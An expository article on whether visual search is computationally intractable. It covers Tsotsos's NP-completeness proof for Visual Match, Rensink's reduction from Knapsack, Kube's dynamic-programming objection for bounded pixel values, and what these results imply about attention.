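# The computational complexity of vision: is seeing intractable, and does that explain attention?

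## What does it mean to measure how hard seeing is?

The computational complexity of vision is the study of how much time and machinery it takes to get from an image to an answer about what the image shows. It uses the methods of computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as the input gets larger. John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University in Toronto, developed most of the subject in a series of papers that began in 1987. His *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990) sets out a puzzle. Visual search in its general form is intractable, which roughly means that no realistic machine could be sure of finishing it in a useful time, yet people and animals search with their eyes constantly and do it well. Tsotsos argues that they reduce the general problem to a manageable one, and that attention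 is a large part of how they do so.

A proof that a formally defined problem is hard does not show that a brain or a program is solving that problem, so claims about brains and machines need separate support.

### An image in, an answer out

To measure how hard a task is, we first have to define it exactly. In *Tractable Cognition*, a dissertation on the idea that all cognition must be tractable, the psychologist Iris van Rooij (2003) models a cognitive task as a mathematical function: a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and a rule that assigns an output to each input. For vision, the input might be a grid of pixels, each with a number for its brightness. The output might be a label, a location, or "yes" or "no". Complexity theorists mostly work with yes-or-no versions ("is there a red circle in this image?"), because results about these often carry over to versions that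 require a more detailed answer ("where is it?").

The visual task that matters most here is visual search, which psychologists study in the laboratory. A participant looks at a screen of perhaps a dozen items and presses one key if a particular item, the target, is there and another key if it is not. The other items are called distractors, and the total number of items is the set size. Psychologists vary the set size from trial to trial and plot response time against it. The line is almost flat for a red circle among green ones, but for other targets each extra item adds tens of milliseconds. Duncan and Humphreys found in 1989, as Tsotsos (2017) recounts in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*, that search gets harder the more the target resembles the distractors and the less the distractors resemble one another, and that difficulty varies along a continuum.

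The slope of that line is a growth rate measured in people, the extra time they take for a given increase in input. Complexity theory also deals with growth rates, but as properties of the task itself, whoever or whatever performs it. It also covers the steps within the task. Someone searching a display has to go through the items and decide whether each candidate matches the target. That decision is not trivial when the image is noisy, and Tsotsos's formal results concern this matching step.

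### The level that Marr left out

David Marr, a neuroscientist whose 1982 book *Vision* still frames much of the field, held that we must understand any information-processing machine at three levels. The first, computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second, representation and algorithm, covers how the machine encodes its input and output and the steps that turn one into the other. The third, hardware, covers how physical parts carry out those steps. The levels are fairly independent, since many algorithms can compute the same function and the same algorithm can run on neurons or silicon. Marr thought the computational theory should come first, because an algorithm is easier to understand once we know what problem it solves.

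Tsotsos objects that a theorist who follows Marr's order of work could finish the first level, be satisfied with it, and never find out that nothing physical could carry out the computation it describes. Sensible, well-defined computations of this kind are easy to write down. Some would need more hardware than exists, or more time than the age of the universe. For others no algorithm exists at all, and the classic example is Alan Turing's problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt.

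Tsotsos therefore added a fourth level, the complexity level, with three questions. How complex is the problem? How does that complexity compare with the available resources? If the problem is intractable or the resources fall short, how can one reframe it so that it can be solved? He reasons that because brains do manage to see, a problem that is intractable or beyond their resources cannot be the one they are solving, so its definition must be wrong.

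Others before him had asked that theories of vision match the means of carrying them out. In 1972 Leonard Uhr proposed "recognition cones", stacks of layers in which each layer summarises the one below at a coarser resolution. This leaves fewer locations to examine at the top, although Uhr only hinted at what this saves. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this requirement explicit in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people carry out complex acts, such as recognising what is in a picture, in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for fewer than about 100 neural steps in sequence.

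This simple arithmetic rules out any theory in which recognition is a long chain of operations carried out one after another. But it doesn't limit how many neurons can work in parallel at each step, or show how the number of neurons or steps needed grows with the size of the image. Tsotsos calls such reasoning a counting argument, and he turned to complexity theory for a formal version.

### Counting steps

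Suppose the task is to find the brightest of the P pixels in an image. One method compares every pixel with every other, which takes about P² comparisons. A better method goes through the image once, keeping track of the brightest pixel so far, which takes P − 1. No method can skip a pixel, since the skipped one might be the brightest. The difficulty of a problem is the number of steps the best possible algorithm needs, so here it grows in proportion to P, not P². For many problems, nobody knows what that number is. Finding a slow method doesn't show that a problem is hard, because a faster one might exist. Showing that requires a proof that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

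Two conventions keep the comparison fair. The first is big-O notation, which keeps only the rate at which the number of steps grows. A number of steps f(P) is O(g(P)) if there is a constant c such that f(P) never exceeds c × g(P) once P is large enough. For example, 3P² + 50P is O(P²), because it is at most 4P² from P = 50 onwards. The second convention is to count the worst case, which is the number of steps taken on the least favourable input of each size.

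Van Rooij points out that replacing the worst case, which may seem too pessimistic, with the average case often changes little. Finding a number in an unordered list of n numbers takes n steps at worst and about n/2 on average, and both grow in proportion to n. Finding one particular subset of n things takes 2ⁿ tries at worst and about half that on average, which is still exponential. She allows that the two measures can grow at different rates when some inputs are much more common than others. Vision is an obvious candidate for this exception, because images of the real world look nothing like random dots.

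Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if none does. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size P, such as P² or P³. The definition is crude, since even P¹⁰⁰ counts as tractable, but it captures an enormous difference in running time. Tsotsos asks his readers to imagine a sky full of stars and say which of them form a hexagon. If the parts of the target may lie anywhere, and nothing known about the target narrows the choice, then any subset of the image's pixels could be the right one. Each pixel is either in the subset or out of it, so P pixels have 2ᴾ subsets. The last column below assumes a machine that tests a billion subsets a second.

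| Image | Pixels (P) | P² | Subsets (2ᴾ) | Time to test every subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 625 | 33,554,432 | 0.03 seconds |
| 6 × 6 | 36 | 1,296 | 6.87 × 10¹⁰ | 69 seconds |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 2,401 | 5.63 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 days |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 4,096 | 1.84 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Billions of neurons working at once do little to make testing every subset feasible. As van Rooij explains, S processors can cut a job of f(n) steps to f(n)/S at best, and when f(n) is exponential, dividing it by a fixed number hardly matters. Doubling the number of processors lets the search cover exactly one more pixel in the same time. If each of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain could test a whole subset in a single step, then in Feldman and Ballard's 100 steps they could together test every subset of 42 pixels, fewer than the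 49 in a 7 × 7 patch. Adding processors as fast as the subsets multiply would keep the time short, but a 10 × 10 image would then need more than 10²⁸ neurons, so the limit would be space instead of time.

This arithmetic applies only to brute-force search. It shows that a visual system cannot work by testing every subset, but it doesn't rule out a more efficient algorithm that reaches the same answers.

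### Hard to find, easy to check

The theory of NP-completeness is the standard tool for arguing that a problem is unlikely to have a much faster solution than trying every possibility. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, introduces the theory with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. Yet checking a given list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

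P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence, like the list of names, that a machine can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) Every problem in P is also in NP. No one knows whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check also has answers that are quick to find.

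Reduction links these problems. A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, a second request might be for 300 users, no two of whom are friends. The friends problem can be translated into this one by deleting every friendship in the network and joining every pair of strangers. A group of mutual friends in the old network becomes a group of mutual strangers in the new one. Anyone with a fast method for finding strangers could therefore find friends fast, so the strangers problem is at least as hard as the friends problem. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it, rather than the reverse.

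A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook found the first NP-complete problem, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Researchers have since linked tens of thousands of other problems to it by reductions, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. In 1989 Tsotsos added a vision problem, that of matching part of an image to a target.

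NP-complete problems are intractable if P differs from NP, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved that it does. Most computer scientists believe that it does, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. The usual reasons are that many people have looked for fast methods for NP-complete problems and failed, and that a fast method for any one of these problems would give fast methods for all of them. The second reason is more compelling, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

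In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this statement about sums and products as a long-recognised "warmup" to P ≠ NP. It does not settle whether P ≠ NP, since circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Aaronson wrote that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, but Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judges that it "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

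An earlier result from the same autumn matters more for reading the literature on vision. Many researchers had assumed not only that P ≠ NP but also the stronger exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability, even with only three variables to a clause, needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved this false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any 2ᶜⁿ but still faster than every polynomial. As far as anyone knows, satisfiability still can't be solved in polynomial time, but it no longer counts as exponential in the strict sense. Van Rooij wrote in 2003 that NP-hardness was very strong evidence of exponential running time, and papers on vision often make the same inference.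 That inference now needs a separate argument for each problem. The new algorithm doesn't speed up Subset Sum, for instance, and the best methods for that problem still take about 2 to the power n/2. Subset Sum is closely related to the problem Tsotsos used in his proof, and both become easy when the numbers in them are small.

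## What exactly has been proved about finding a pattern in an image?

In *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, Tsotsos (1989) asked how hard the visual search task is, because many computer models of the time drew on data from visual search experiments. He proved two theorems about the matching step, which he formalized as Visual Match, the problem of deciding whether a goal image appears in a test image, within some error. The problem is NP-complete if nothing determines in advance which pixels to compare; otherwise, the work grows linearly with the number of items in the display.

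### Two sums and two thresholds

Lay the goal image over the test image, so that every location holds one pixel from each. A pixel carries one or more measurements, such as brightness, colour, depth or motion, and each measurement is a whole number. Write i(x, j) for the j-th measurement of the test image at location x, and g(x, j) for the corresponding measurement of the goal image. Two numbers then describe how well the images agree at x:

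- correlation: corr(x) = the sum over j of g(x, j) × i(x, j)
- difference: diff(x) = the sum over j of |g(x, j) − i(x, j)|

The input also includes two thresholds, a difference limit θ and a correlation goal φ. Visual Match is the problem of deciding whether there is a subset of the pixels whose differences add up to at most θ and whose correlations add up to at least φ. Any subset is allowed, and its pixels don't have to be adjacent.

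Neither total can fall as the set grows, so the whole image would always be the best choice if there were no difference limit. If there were no correlation goal, the empty set would pass. The difficulty comes from having to meet both conditions at once.

In the 5 × 5 example below, each pixel has one measurement, a shade from 1 (white) to 4 (black). The goal image is a black upside-down Y on white, and the test image is a noisy version of it. Each cell lists one row's five pixels from left to right.

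| Row | Test image | Goal image | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 1 2 2 1 | 1 1 4 1 1 | 1 0 2 1 0 | 2 1 8 2 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 3 1 3 | 1 1 4 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 2 | 1 1 12 1 3 |
| 3 | 1 1 4 1 1 | 1 1 4 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 16 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 3 2 3 1 | 1 4 1 4 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 1 12 2 12 1 |
| 5 | 4 1 1 1 4 | 4 1 1 1 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 16 1 1 1 16 |

Over the whole image, the differences add up to 10 and the correlations to 115. With a difference limit of 4 and a correlation goal of 100, the whole image fails because 10 is more than 4, but some subset might still pass. Seventeen pixels match perfectly, so they add 62 to the correlation and nothing to the difference. Three pixels of the Y are dark grey where they should be black. Each adds 1 to the difference and 12 to the correlation, which brings the totals to 3 and 98. The difference can now rise by only 1 more. The top pixel of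 the Y would add 8 to the correlation, but it would add 2 to the difference. Any one of three light grey specks in the background adds 1 to the difference and 2 to the correlation, which brings the correlation to 100, so the answer is "yes". Only three of the image's 33,554,432 subsets pass, one for each speck, and none would pass with a correlation goal of 101.

This is a rather crude measure of likeness. A perfect match between black pixels scores 16 and one between white pixels scores 1, while dark grey against black, a mismatch, scores 12. But a better measure would not necessarily make the problem easier. The proof requires only that each pixel adds a gain and a penalty, and that an image can combine gains and penalties of different sizes fairly freely.

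The problem allows scattered subsets so that a match can leave out points where noise or an object in front has altered the test image, as Rensink (1989) explains in *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match*. For example, a cat behind a fence is visible only in strips, and a sensible matching procedure should ignore the fence.

Under the definition, the two images are compared in one fixed alignment, with no search for the goal's position in the test image. Trying every position would only multiply the work by the number of positions, which is not enough to make a problem intractable by the standards of complexity theory. Visual Match is hard because of the choice of which pixels to count, even when the goal is already in the right place.

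### What "unbounded" forbids

Tsotsos calls the hard version of the task unbounded. In *Random Polyhedral Scenes*, Solbach, Voland and colleagues (2018), including Tsotsos, explain that this means "no target-based guidance can be used". *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* goes further. It gives the solver a function that quickly checks whether a given subset matches, but the solver may not examine how the function works to find out where to look.

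Tsotsos concedes that this restriction is unusual. He imposed it because Marr's approach to vision left out guidance from knowledge of the scene or the task, and he wanted to show that such an approach could not cope with every stimulus. Marr had limited his claims to roughly the first 160 milliseconds of processing, and to stimuli with a clear boundary between the target and its background.

The NP-completeness proof does not establish that a solver can only submit one subset at a time and receive a "yes" or a "no". A solver restricted in this way would have to submit all 2ᴾ subsets in the worst case, because as long as every answer has been "no", any untested subset might still be the match. This argument does not depend on whether P equals NP.

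The NP-completeness theorem covers solvers with much more freedom. They may read every measurement in both images, along with the thresholds, and use any regularity they find. If P differs from NP, which is unproved, no solver can be right on every input and run in polynomial time. The theorem therefore applies to more methods than the word "unbounded" suggests, but its conclusion is weaker because it depends on that assumption and doesn't show that the number of steps must be anywhere near 2ᴾ.

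*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* also describes the proof as showing that no single solution is optimal for all instances of the problem. Taken literally, that is wrong, because testing every subset is a single method that always gives the right answer. If P differs from NP, the theorem rules out a single method that is always both right and fast. Tsotsos puts it better elsewhere in the paper, where he writes of solutions that are both optimal and "realizable".

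### From packing a bag to matching an image

Visual Match is in NP because a machine can quickly check a proposed subset by adding up its correlations and differences and comparing the totals with the thresholds. To show that Visual Match is also NP-hard, Tsotsos reduced Knapsack, known to be NP-complete since the 1970s, to it.

In the Knapsack problem, each item in a set has a value v and a size s, both positive whole numbers. The problem is to decide whether some subset of the items has a total size of at most B and a total value of at least K. Suppose B and K are both 10. A tent has value 7 and size 6, while a stove and a lamp each have value 5 and size 5. The tent offers the most value for its size, but it leaves no room for either of the others, so the total value is 7. Packing the stove and lamp instead gives 10. With hundreds of items, it is hard to keep track of how each choice limits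 the others.

Knapsack resembles Visual Match, with items corresponding to pixels, values to correlations and sizes to differences. Rensink also states a simplified form of Visual Match, in which the input is just a list of locations, each with a given correlation and difference. This form is Knapsack under different names, so it is NP-complete.

The reduction takes more work for images, because their correlations and differences both come from the same measurements. If a pixel has one measurement and its correlation is 12, the two numbers multiplied together must be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or 1 and 12. Its difference can then only be 1, 4 or 11, so no such pixel can represent a Knapsack item with value 12 and size 7. The reduction therefore has to build images that can produce any combination of value and size.

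Tsotsos did this with real numbers of limited precision, which made the proof complicated. Rensink, then at the University of British Columbia, set out to simplify it with a translation that uses only whole numbers.

1. Find the largest value, Vmax, and the largest size, Smax, among the items.
2. Make two images, each one pixel high and as many pixels wide as there are items.
3. Give every pixel Vmax + Smax measurements, each of them 0 or 1.
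4. In the test image, take the pixel for an item with value v and size s. Set the first v of its first Vmax measurements to 1 and the rest of them to 0. Then set the first s of its last Smax measurements to 1 and the rest of those to 0.
5. In the goal image, copy the first Vmax measurements from the test image and set the last Smax to 0.

For the example, Vmax is 7 and Smax is 6. The stove becomes a test pixel with measurements 1111100 111110 and a goal pixel with measurements 1111100 000000. The first block is the same in both pixels and contains five 1s, so it adds 5 to the correlation and nothing to the difference. In the second block, the test pixel has five 1s where the goal pixel has 0s, which adds 5 to the difference and nothing to the correlation. In general, the pixel for an item has correlation v and difference s. With φ = K and θ = B, a subset of pixels passes exactly when the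 corresponding items fit in the bag and are worth enough.

### A gap in the proof, and how to close it

Rensink's translation from Knapsack preserves the answer, but in general it takes exponential time just to write down the images. Rensink ends by writing that every operation in the translation clearly takes polynomial time, which is wrong because of how the numbers are written. Knapsack's numbers are in ordinary digits, and a number with d digits can be almost as large as 10ᵈ. The images represent the same numbers as rows of ones, with one entry for each unit. Three items whose values and sizes have 30 digits each take up only a few lines of text, but each pixel in the translated image would need more than 10²⁹ measurements.

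A reduction has to be fast, so this one fails. Restricting Knapsack to numbers small enough to keep the images a reasonable size wouldn't help, because Knapsack is then easy, and a reduction from an easy problem doesn't show that the other problem is hard. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* cites Rensink's report as a replication of the main proof by a different approach. The report does replicate the proof for the stripped-down problem, but its printed argument doesn't prove the result for actual images.

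The gap closes if each pixel has two whole-number measurements in place of the long rows of ones. Let V be the largest value among the items. For an item with value v and size s, give the test image the pair (v, V × s − v + 1) and the goal image the pair (1, 0). The second measurement is never negative, because s is at least 1 and V is at least v. The correlation is then

v × 1 + (V × s − v + 1) × 0 = v

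and the difference is

(v − 1) + (V × s − v + 1) = V × s.

Every difference is V times the size it stands for, so the difference limit has to be V times the size limit, or V × B. The correlation goal stays at K. A product of two numbers has no more digits than the two have between them, so the images take little longer to write down than the list of items. For the tent, the stove and the lamp, V is 7:

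| Item | Value | Size | Test pixel | Goal pixel | Correlation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 7 | 6 | (7, 36) | (1, 0) | 7 | 42 |
| Stove | 5 | 5 | (5, 31) | (1, 0) | 5 | 35 |
| Lamp | 5 | 5 | (5, 31) | (1, 0) | 5 | 35 |

The difference limit is 7 × 10 = 70. The stove and lamp pixels have a total difference of 70 and a total correlation of 10, so they pass, as they should. Pairing the tent pixel with either of the others gives a difference of 77, which fails.

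The problem is hard even with a single measurement per pixel, as in the 5 × 5 example. The easiest starting point for the proof is Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of n positive whole numbers add up to exactly T. The image has n pixels, one for each number. The goal image has shade 1 everywhere, and the test image has shade (n + 1) × a + 1 at the pixel for the number a. That pixel's difference is therefore (n + 1) × a, and its correlation is (n + 1) × a + 1. Both thresholds are (n + 1) × T. The difference limit prevents the chosen numbers from adding up to more than T. If they add up to T − 1 or less, the correlation is at most (n + 1) × (T − 1) + n, which is one below the threshold. So a subset of pixels passes only if its numbers add up to T.

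The problem is just as hard when the chosen pixels must form a single connected region. To show this, we can put the pixels from the previous paragraph in the top row of an image and add a bottom row that has shade 1 throughout in both images. Each pixel in the bottom row has difference 0 and correlation 1, so we raise the correlation goal by n. Choosing the whole bottom row then adds no difference, makes up the increase in the goal, and connects any pixels chosen from the top row. The problem does become easy if the region must be a rectangle, because there are so few rectangles. A 5 × 5 image has only 225 of them, compared with more than 33 million subsets of pixels.

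These constructions also show that the theorem has little to do with patterns in the everyday sense. Each of Rensink's images is a single row of pixels, and he says that the shape of the images makes no difference. Scrambling the pixels of the test image and the goal image in the same way would not change the answer to Visual Match. The problem does not involve lines, corners or surfaces, although real objects have many of them and a visual system could use them to decide which pixels belong together.

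The constructions need large numbers. When the measurements are small, the problem is easy, even though the pixels that correspond to objects are just as unpredictable. This contradicts Tsotsos's claim that the hardness is due "solely" to that unpredictability. On this basis, Kube (1991) objected in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP* to applying the theorem to biological vision.

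### From matching to search

Visual Match is only one step of a visual search, so the theorem alone doesn't show that search as a whole is hard. Rensink describes Tsotsos as reducing visual search to Visual Match. In the technical sense of "reduce", that would show only that search is no harder than matching. Proving that search is hard requires reducing Visual Match to search, which is easy to do. A search display with a single candidate, which may be noisy or partly hidden, is an instance of Visual Match. Any method that handles all search displays therefore handles Visual Match too, so general visual search is at least as hard.

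*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* goes further, arguing that every visual task is at least as hard as matching because all perceptual judgements compare one stimulus with another. But a task inherits the hardness of matching only if it requires matching in its full generality. Judging which of two lamps is brighter involves comparing two numbers, without choosing which pixels to compare, so it can be easy even if general matching is hard.

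### When the relevant pixels are known

The second theorem concerns bounded search, in which the solver can use knowledge of the target to limit what it considers. In the simplest case, the solver knows which pixels the target would cover. It adds up the correlations and differences over those pixels and compares the two totals with the thresholds. Each pixel enters the sums once, so one comparison takes time linear in the number of pixels. With several items on display, the solver repeats the comparison for each, so the time is linear in the number of items, as Tsotsos states it.

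The hard and easy versions of the problem differ in the information given about the target. In the hard version, the solver is given the complete goal image, with every measurement in it, and the problem is still NP-complete. The input to the easy version also specifies which pixels have to count, which leaves one candidate subset to check instead of 2ᴾ.

Solbach and colleagues write that even small amounts of task guidance can turn an exponential problem into a linear one. They also have in mind experiments on interpreting line drawings, but the 1989 theorem alone doesn't show that a small amount is enough. Specifying one subset of an image's P pixels takes P yes-or-no facts, one for each pixel. In bounded search, the solver gets all of these facts at the start, which removes everything that made the unbounded version difficult.

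Bounded search can also give a different answer from unbounded search. In the 5 × 5 example, the goal's seven black pixels form the Y, and over those pixels the difference is 5 and the correlation is 92. With a difference limit of 4 and a correlation goal of 100, the bounded answer is "no", whether the solver counts the Y or the whole image. The unbounded answer was "yes", because the solver could leave out the badly faded pixel at the top of the Y and make up the correlation with background pixels. Knowing which pixels to count therefore replaced the question with an easier one. The easier question may well be the better one here, as it's hard to see why matching background should make up for a missing piece of the target. For the cat behind the fence, though, a solver that counts every pixel in the cat's outline will also count the fence, so it needs either a higher difference limit or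 some way of knowing where the fence is.

Other versions of the problem fall between these two. In one, the solver knows the target's outline, but up to two of the target's pixels may be hidden. A target of 1,000 pixels then gives 500,501 subsets to test, which is a lot of work for a brain but trivial for a computer. For any fixed number of hidden pixels, the number of subsets grows only polynomially with the size of the target. If a fixed fraction of the target may be hidden, such as a tenth, the number grows exponentially. How much information the solver needs therefore depends on how badly the image may be damaged.

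Based on the contrast between his two theorems, Tsotsos called the first "the strongest possible evidence for the abandonment of purely bottom-up schemes" that are supposed to deal with vision in its full generality. Bottom-up schemes are those driven by the image alone. His conclusion depends heavily on the requirement of full generality, because the theorem leaves open whether a bottom-up scheme could succeed by making occasional mistakes, or by handling only the images that the world tends to produce. The theorem also doesn't separate bottom-up schemes from others, since a solver with complete knowledge of the goal image, which is hardly bottom-up, still faces an NP-complete problem if it must consider every subset.

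As evidence that people solve the bounded version, Solbach and colleagues cite the many search experiments in which response time rises linearly with the number of items. The second theorem is consistent with this, but so are many other accounts, because any procedure that goes through the items one at a time and spends about the same time on each will produce a straight line, whatever it does with each item. In a display of a dozen small, well-separated shapes, the experimenter has also already mostly decided which pixels belong together.

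## Does the proof apply to real images?

The hardness proof for Visual Match needs images whose measurements are numbers with many digits. A pixel in an ordinary greyscale photograph has a brightness between 0 and 255. Paul Kube, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the difference is decisive: when the measurements are small, a standard algorithm finds the exact answer without testing every subset. He first objected in *Complexity is complicated* (1990), one of the commentaries that the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed alongside Tsotsos's article, and he returned to the subject a year later. Another pair of commentators, Heathcote and Mewhort (1990), put the question in their title, *Is unbounded visual search intractable?*

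### A table instead of a list of subsets

Kube's algorithm uses dynamic programming, a technique that solves small versions of a problem first and stores the results for use in larger ones. Take the pixels in any fixed order, and let BEST(i, j) be the highest total correlation that any subset of the first i pixels can reach with a total difference of at most j. Before the solver has considered any pixels, BEST(0, j) is 0 for every budget j. After that,

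BEST(i, j) = the larger of BEST(i − 1, j) and corr(i) + BEST(i − 1, j − diff(i)).

The first option leaves pixel i out. The second includes it, which adds its correlation but leaves less of the allowed difference j for the earlier pixels, so it applies only if diff(i) is no more than j. In either case, the selection from the first i − 1 pixels must be the best one within the remaining allowed difference, because a better selection would improve the whole solution. With n pixels and a difference limit of θ, the answer to Visual Match is "yes" exactly when BEST(n, θ) is at least the correlation goal φ.

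In the 5 × 5 example with the noisy upside-down Y, the difference limit was 4, so the budget j runs from 0 to 4. The table below starts with the seventeen pixels that match perfectly and then adds the other eight. The brackets give each pixel's difference and correlation.

| Pixels considered so far | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 perfect matches | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
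| plus the faded top of the Y (2, 8) | 62 | 62 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| plus one dark grey pixel of the Y (1, 12) | 62 | 74 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| plus a second (1, 12) | 62 | 74 | 86 | 86 | 94 |
| plus a third (1, 12) | 62 | 74 | 86 | 98 | 98 |
| plus the dark grey speck (2, 3) | 62 | 74 | 86 | 98 | 98 |
| plus three light grey specks (1, 2 each) | 62 | 74 | 86 | 98 | 100 |

In the last column, where the budget is 4, the best choice changes as more pixels are considered. After two dark grey pixels, it includes the top of the Y, for a total of 62 + 8 + 12 + 12 = 94. Once the third dark grey pixel is available, dropping the top and taking all three gives 98. Adding one of the specks then uses up the last unit of difference and brings the total to 100, the best possible correlation. As before, a goal of 100 gives "yes" and a goal of 101 gives "no", but the full table has only 25 × 5 = 125 entries, compared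 with 33,554,432 subsets. Each entry takes one comparison and at most one addition.

In general the table has n × (θ + 1) entries, so the running time is O(nθ). Kube also expressed the running time in terms of λ, the largest brightness value. Each pixel can add at most λ to the difference, so the whole image adds at most nλ. If θ is at least nλ, the difference limit excludes nothing, and the solver can take every pixel and check the correlation. Otherwise θ is less than nλ, so the running time is O(n²λ).

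For a 10 × 10 image with brightness values up to 255, the table has at most 2.55 million entries. A machine that fills in a billion entries a second would finish in less than three thousandths of a second, whereas testing every subset would take 40 trillion years. A photograph of a million pixels could need 2.55 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take about three days, so the time grows with image size but far more slowly than exponentially.

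### Hard only when the numbers are long

Kube's algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time, which means that its running time is polynomial in the numerical values in the input but not in the number of digits needed to write them. Complexity theory measures a number in the input by its digits, so the algorithm doesn't prove that P equals NP, even though the problem is NP-complete. One more digit in θ makes the input one character longer and the table ten times larger. If the 25 pixels had measurements of 30 digits and θ were about as long, the table would have more than 10³⁰ entries, and testing all 33 million subsets would be much quicker.

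Complexity theorists distinguish two kinds of hardness on this basis. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when no number in the input is larger than some polynomial in the input's length. The problem of finding 300 mutual friends is strongly NP-hard because its only number is the size of the group, which can't usefully exceed the size of the network. A problem is weakly NP-hard if its hardness depends on large numbers. Knapsack, Subset Sum and Visual Match are weakly NP-hard, unless P equals NP and the distinction disappears.

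For the table to need as many entries as a 10 × 10 image has subsets of pixels, the brightest pixel would need a value of about 10²⁶, a 27-digit number. The required length grows by roughly three digits for every ten pixels, so a million-pixel photograph would need brightness values some 300,000 digits long. Cameras record brightness to only a few digits. Neurons are unlikely to do much better, because a neuron that fires at most a few hundred times a second can produce only a few dozen different spike counts in a tenth of a second.

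Tsotsos defined his measurements as real numbers of limited precision, which doesn't rule out such values. A number with two decimal places can still be as large as one likes, and the proof depends on there being no upper limit. As Rensink notes, multiplying by a suitable factor turns fixed-precision numbers into whole numbers. Once the range is fixed as well as the precision, λ is a constant that doesn't depend on the image, so O(n²λ) becomes O(n²) and Visual Match is in P.

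Extra measurements per pixel, such as colour, depth and motion, don't make the problem hard again. With twelve measurements of up to 255 each, one pixel can add at most 3,060 to the difference, so the table grows by a factor of twelve. Rensink's rows of zeros and ones don't make it hard either, because anyone who had such an enormous image could solve the problem in time polynomial in its size.

This is the dilemma behind the title of Kube's 1991 paper. Unbounded visual search is NP-complete if its numbers can be arbitrary, but then it does not describe any real eye. Restricting it to numbers that an eye could register means it is no longer NP-complete, unless P equals NP. The mathematics is sound, and Tsotsos has not disputed it.

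### Coming within one pixel of the best match

A visual system that could tolerate a small error would not need the table. It could use a simpler approach to Knapsack that George Dantzig described in 1957, in a paper that both Kube and Tsotsos cite. For Visual Match, the system would rank the pixels by how much correlation they give per unit of difference, with perfect matches first. It would then take pixels in that order until one didn't fit within the difference limit.

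In the example, the procedure first takes the seventeen perfect matches, then the three dark grey pixels of the Y, which give 12 units of correlation per unit of difference. The total correlation is then 98 and the total difference is 3. The top of the Y is next and gives 4 per unit, but adding it would raise the difference to 5, so the procedure stops.

To see how far 98 can be from the optimum, suppose the solver could take a fraction of a pixel. It would fill the last unit of difference with half of the top pixel, for a correlation of 98 + 4 = 102. No other choice could do better, because every unit of difference has gone to the pixels that add the most correlation per unit. Whole pixels can't do better than fractions, so the true optimum lies between 98 and 102. By the same reasoning, the ranking falls short of the optimum for every image by less than the correlation of the first pixel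 that didn't fit.

With 256 shades, one pixel's correlation is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025. Two well-matched million-pixel photographs with a typical brightness of around 100 have a total correlation near 10 billion, so the error is less than a thousandth of one per cent of that total. The ranking would leave Visual Match undecided only if the correlation goal fell within that margin, and it's hard to imagine a reason for setting a goal so precisely. Sorting a million pixels takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

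So on realistic images the exact problem can be solved in polynomial time, and a nearly exact version is easy. Visual Match is hard because it can require distinguishing totals that are extremely close, like the weight of a bag packed exactly to its limit and that of one a gram over.

### What Tsotsos's reply gives up

Tsotsos (1991), in *Is complexity theory appropriate for analyzing biological systems?*, answered Kube by surveying the efficient methods for Knapsack. Looking back in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*, he accepts that these methods are valid but says they "do not really help", because they rely on elements with no biological counterpart and their running times do not reflect human performance. He calls his approach "a non-standard use of complexity theory", since it rules out solutions that a brain could not plausibly carry out.

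The complaint about biology has some force against the table. Each pixel's row of entries depends only on the previous pixel's row, so a large enough group of neurons could fill in a whole row at once. But the rows must be filled in order, so a million pixels take a million steps, or about 83 minutes at five milliseconds a step. Solving separate parts of the image simultaneously and merging the results in pairs would take only about twenty rounds. However, each merge must compare every way of dividing the budget between the two parts, and with large budgets this needs far more units than a brain has.

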